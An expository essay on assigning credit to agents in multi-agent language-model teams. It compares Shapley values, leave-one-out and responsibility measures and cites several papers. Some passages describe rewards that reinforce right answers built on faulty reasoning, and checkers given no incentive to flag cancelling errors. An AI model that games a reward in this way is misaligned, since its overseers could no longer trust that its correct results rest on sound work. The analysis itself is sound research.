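| 7–4 | Right | 0 | 0.24 | 1/2 |
| 7–4 | Wrong | 0 | −0.18 | 0 |
| 6–5 | Right | 1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 6–5 | Wrong | 0 | −0.24 | 0 |
| 5–6 | Right | 0 | 0.24 | n/a |
| 5–6 | Wrong | 0 | −0.20 | n/a |

In Chockler and Halpern's example of an 11–0 vote, each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6 because five other voters would have to change sides, making the vote 6–5, before any remaining vote became decisive.

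The Shapley value gives right voters positive credit and wrong voters negative credit, even when the team loses, because it includes smaller votes in which each ballot matters more. Leave-one-out gives everyone zero except the right voters in the 6–5 result, so a trainer that used it would learn almost nothing from the other votes. However, if each agent submits its own answer, the trainer can grade those answers directly and get the same signs with much less computation.

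Degrees of responsibility can also overstate a contribution. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers two voters, one with 1,000 votes and one with a single vote. If the first voter may split its votes, the second has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because an even split would make the single vote decisive. If the first voter casts all its votes as a block, the block always decides the result, so the second voter's Shapley value is 0. The degree of responsibility depends heavily on which hypothetical changes the model allows.

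### A checker with nothing to correct

In the original team of retriever A, solver B and checker C, C corrects a wrong answer on one question in ten. On the other questions, adding C to any coalition makes no difference to the result, so C gets zero credit under both rules, whether it checked every line or only wrote "looks fine".

The Shapley value can also credit C for a correction it didn't need to make. Suppose B can't answer a question from memory, but A's document leads it to the right solution, and C approves the solution. If A had been absent, C would have corrected B's mistake. The team therefore answers correctly only if it includes B and at least one of A and C, so the Shapley values are 2/3 for B and 1/6 each for A and C. A and C get equal credit even though C's check didn't change the answer.

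Chockler and Halpern offer another way to credit a careful checker. Their "degree of blame" is an agent's expected degree of responsibility, given what it knew before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets, and nobody knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

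The same calculation works for good outcomes. Before C sees the solution, a real check has a one-in-ten chance of correcting the answer, so its expected degree of responsibility is 0.1 on every question. This equals C's average leave-one-out credit, but it doesn't depend on whether a given solution contained an error. In training, this would give C a steadier reward for checking, provided the trainer could estimate how often checks help and tell a real check from an empty one.

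Failures raise the opposite problem. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for finding the causes of team failures, attributes each failure to the step at which it becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to catch it, the benchmark attributes the failure to the verifier. By the but-for test, both agents caused the failure, since better work by either would have prevented it. This rule is useful for finding the last safeguard that failed, but as a training signal it would not penalize the agent that invented the fact.

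### Agents that react to each other

Actual causation is harder to define when one agent's action depends on another's. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) study this problem in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, using a general model of teams whose members act over time and each see only part of the situation.

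In one of their examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in either a victim's water or their wine. An assassin watches, then poisons the other drink, and the victim dies. A later version of Halpern and Pearl's definition counts the bodyguard's choice of water as a cause of death, because the victim would have lived if the bodyguard had chosen the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water instead, and the victim would still have died.

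Masked runs raise a similar problem. To avoid it, Triantafyllou and colleagues count an action as part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the hypothetical case. They also require that no smaller set of changes would have been enough. Under their definition, only the assassin caused the death.

They raise two further objections to Chockler and Halpern's measure. The measure uses only the cause that gives an agent the highest degree of responsibility, and ignores how many other causes the agent took part in. An agent can also lower its responsibility by planning more harm. An assassin who poisons the water at the first opportunity has a degree of 1, but this falls to 1/2 if the assassin would have tried again at a second opportunity, because preventing the death then takes two changes. Their alternative takes a weighted average over all the causes, and does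 not count the agent's own backup plans in its favour.

In most simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game, at least two of the 12 actions violated the information condition under the later Halpern–Pearl definition. Correcting the violations of both conditions changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a total of 50% to 112%, depending on the method. The choice of definition matters, but the experiment can't show which one is right.

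These methods also require a lot of computation. Chockler and Halpern note that deciding whether an event is a cause is NP-complete even when every variable has only two values, so no known method is fast in every case. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, use a tree search to find causes with less computation. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds degrees of responsibility to a formal logic for systems that involve chance, and considers how agents should act if they know how responsibility will be assigned. With language models, a more basic difficulty is that nobody knows in advance how an agent would respond to a different message, so the developer has to estimate the response from reruns.

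### Right answers from bad reasoning

Scoring only the final answer can reward mistakes. Suppose two agents, A and B, must find a company's total profit over two years, and the company made 5 million each year. A should report one year's profit, but mistakenly reports the two-year total of 10 million. B should double A's figure, but forgets to. The team answers 10 million and receives the full score of 1. Neither agent could have answered alone, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2 and a leave-one-out credit of 1.

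Using correct work as the reference state helps only the Shapley value. Correcting either mistake alone would make the answer wrong, so leave-one-out gives each mistake a credit of 1. The Shapley value gives each mistake 0, since a mistake lowers the score by 1 if it comes first and raises it by 1 if it comes second. Zero is more sensible, but it still doesn't penalise either mistake.

Evidence from single models suggests that right answers often rest on faulty reasoning. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check correct answers to mathematics problems, and it found faulty steps in 20% to 40% of those from three models. When they trained one model with a reward for right answers, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers with faulty reasoning stayed at about 30%. These shares depend on the judge, and they found that many models were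 too critical in that role, for example by objecting to unsimplified fractions.

In a preliminary test, Ding and colleagues treated right answers with faulty reasoning as wrong. Compared with training on the ordinary reward, the model improved more slowly at first but eventually did better on a mathematics competition. Their final method gives 1 for a right answer with sound reasoning, 0 for a right answer with faulty reasoning and −1 for a wrong answer. Early in training, this still encourages a model that rarely reasons soundly to prefer right answers with faulty reasoning to wrong answers.

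*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports a similar pattern for questions that combine text and images. Rewarding only the answer raised accuracy but not the share of answers that were both correct and supported by the reasoning. That share was 47.4% with this reward and 54.7% with one that also ranked correct answers by the quality of their reasoning.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that rewarding correct answers usually does strengthen correct reasoning. For example, if sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 50% of the time, sound reasoning earns more reward on average. It concedes that a model's existing biases can lead to right answers by coincidence, and training may then reinforce those biases.

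The two views are compatible. If accuracy rises from 40% to 60% while 30% of right answers still rest on faulty reasoning, the rate of right answers with sound reasoning rises from 28% to 42%, and the rate of those with faulty reasoning rises from 12% to 18%. Dividing the score among a team's agents would not fix this, because every credit rule divides the same score. A checker rewarded for right answers would gain nothing by pointing out the two cancelling mistakes in the profit calculation, and would lose credit if it corrected only one.

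### Luck and skill

An agent can also get credit for luck. If it guesses on a multiple-choice question and happens to be right, the run gets the same score as if it had known the answer. Averaging over many runs removes this effect from a coalition's value, but not from the credit for a single run.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses Shapley values to separate luck from skill. The players are one agent's successive actions, not the members of a team. In the paper's example, the agent's first action leads to one of two branches. In the "skill" branch, the last action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. In the "luck" branch, a coin toss decides, whatever the agent does. An agent that acts at random gets 0.5 on average in both branches, so an ordinary advantage gives the first action no credit, whichever branch it leads to.

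The method replaces subsets of the actions with what the agent might have done instead, and simulates the result. It keeps the original events as long as the situation and action stay the same, and draws new ones once they differ. An action's credit is its average effect over these subsets.

With only two actions, a skilled win gives 0.125 to the first action and 0.375 to the last. A lucky win gives 0.1875 to each, so the first action gets more credit than in the skilled win. A lucky loss gives each action −0.1875, and the credits in the luck branch average zero.

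In a single run, the last action in the luck branch gets credit because the method tosses a new coin whenever that action changes. If the method kept the original toss, the last action would get exactly zero credit. Because of the new toss, the method separates luck from skill on average, but not in every run.

Li and colleagues prove that replacing the original rewards with these credits does not change which policy is best. In small test environments, their method learned from less experience than earlier methods, some of which never solved the tasks. They did not test it on a team of agents, where a teammate's unpredictable message would be luck for the other agents but skill or error on the teammate's part. The trainer would therefore have to decide which sources of chance to hold fixed. C3 reduces the effect of luck more simply, by averaging the results of several continuations after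 each message.

### Duplicate roles and unused ability in real teams

Redundancy also occurs in working systems. In Lu and colleagues' WorkBench teams, which handle office tasks, two of the specialised agents had the same role, managing customer records and email. Adding the second brought no further gain. Leave-one-out scores were close to zero for most agents, while the Shapley value credited them for contributing to smaller coalitions. The correlation between the two methods' rankings of the agents was only 0.10 to 0.50, depending on how the agents communicated.

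When most leave-one-out scores are close to zero, small errors can change the agents' ranking, so part of the disagreement is probably noise. As noted earlier, the disagreement also made little practical difference. But removing several agents from the WorkBench teams eventually made them much worse, and leave-one-out scores can't predict that, because each score measures the effect of removing one agent while all the others remain.

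*Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives credit for more than doing the task. Four models, ranging from 4 to 32 billion parameters, each propose a plan for a search or coding task. All four then score the plans, and the system picks one by weighing its expected quality against its cost. Only the model that proposed the chosen plan carries out the task. A shared memory of earlier auctions also helps the smaller models improve their plans.

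The researchers calculated Shapley values by running the system with every subset of the models. Without the shared memory, the largest model had the highest value at every difficulty level, although it did not always carry out the most tasks. On the hardest coding tasks, it received 65.8% of the credit and the smallest model received none. With the memory, the largest model's share fell to 30.4% and the smallest model's rose to 9.3%.

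Alazraki and colleagues conclude that the system benefits from the largest model's judgment of other models' plans. Their finding that smaller juries gave worse results supports this. But a model can have a high Shapley value without judging anything. Suppose a large model can solve 60% of tasks, including the 20% that a small model can solve. A perfect router gives that 20% to the small model and the rest to the large one. Together they solve 60% of tasks, and the small model solves a third of those. Their Shapley values are 0.5 for the large model and 0.1 for the small one, so the large model gets five sixths of the credit, partly for tasks that it could have solved but the small model solved instead.

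The researchers' Shapley calculation removed each model from the bidding, the jury and the memory at once, so it measures only the model's total value to the system. They could measure the value of the large model's judging separately by removing that model from the jury but letting it keep bidding for tasks.

### Choosing team members

A developer choosing agents often wants to know their total value. An unused solver may be worth keeping in case the other one fails, and a strong model may be worth including even if cheaper models do most of the work. The Shapley value credits this unused ability, and it is a reasonable measure when the developer doesn't yet know which teammates an agent will have.

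In any team, an agent's Shapley value is also the average amount it adds when each teammate is independently available with probability p, averaged evenly over all values of p from 0 to 1. If either of two agents is enough, each adds 1 − p on average, because it matters only when the other is missing. If both are needed, each adds p. Averaging over p gives 1/2 in both cases.

A developer usually knows more than this about which agents will be available. If each agent is available 99% of the time, a redundant agent adds 0.01 and an indispensable one adds 0.99, which is close to their leave-one-out credits of 0 and 1. Chockler and Halpern suggest using degrees of responsibility to find fragile systems, since a component with a degree of 1 can cause a failure on its own. By this measure, two redundant solvers with degrees of 1/2 are safer than two indispensable ones with degrees of 1.

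Even when credits are used only to choose members, the agents with the highest credits may not form a good team. Suppose A1 and A2 can both answer the same 60% of questions, and D can answer a different 25%. Their Shapley values are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.25. A developer who is limited to two agents and picks those with the highest values gets A1 and A2, which together answer 60% of the questions. Pairing D with either A1 or A2 would raise that to 85%. To find the best pair, the developer should compare the pairs' scores, which an exact Shapley calculation already requires.
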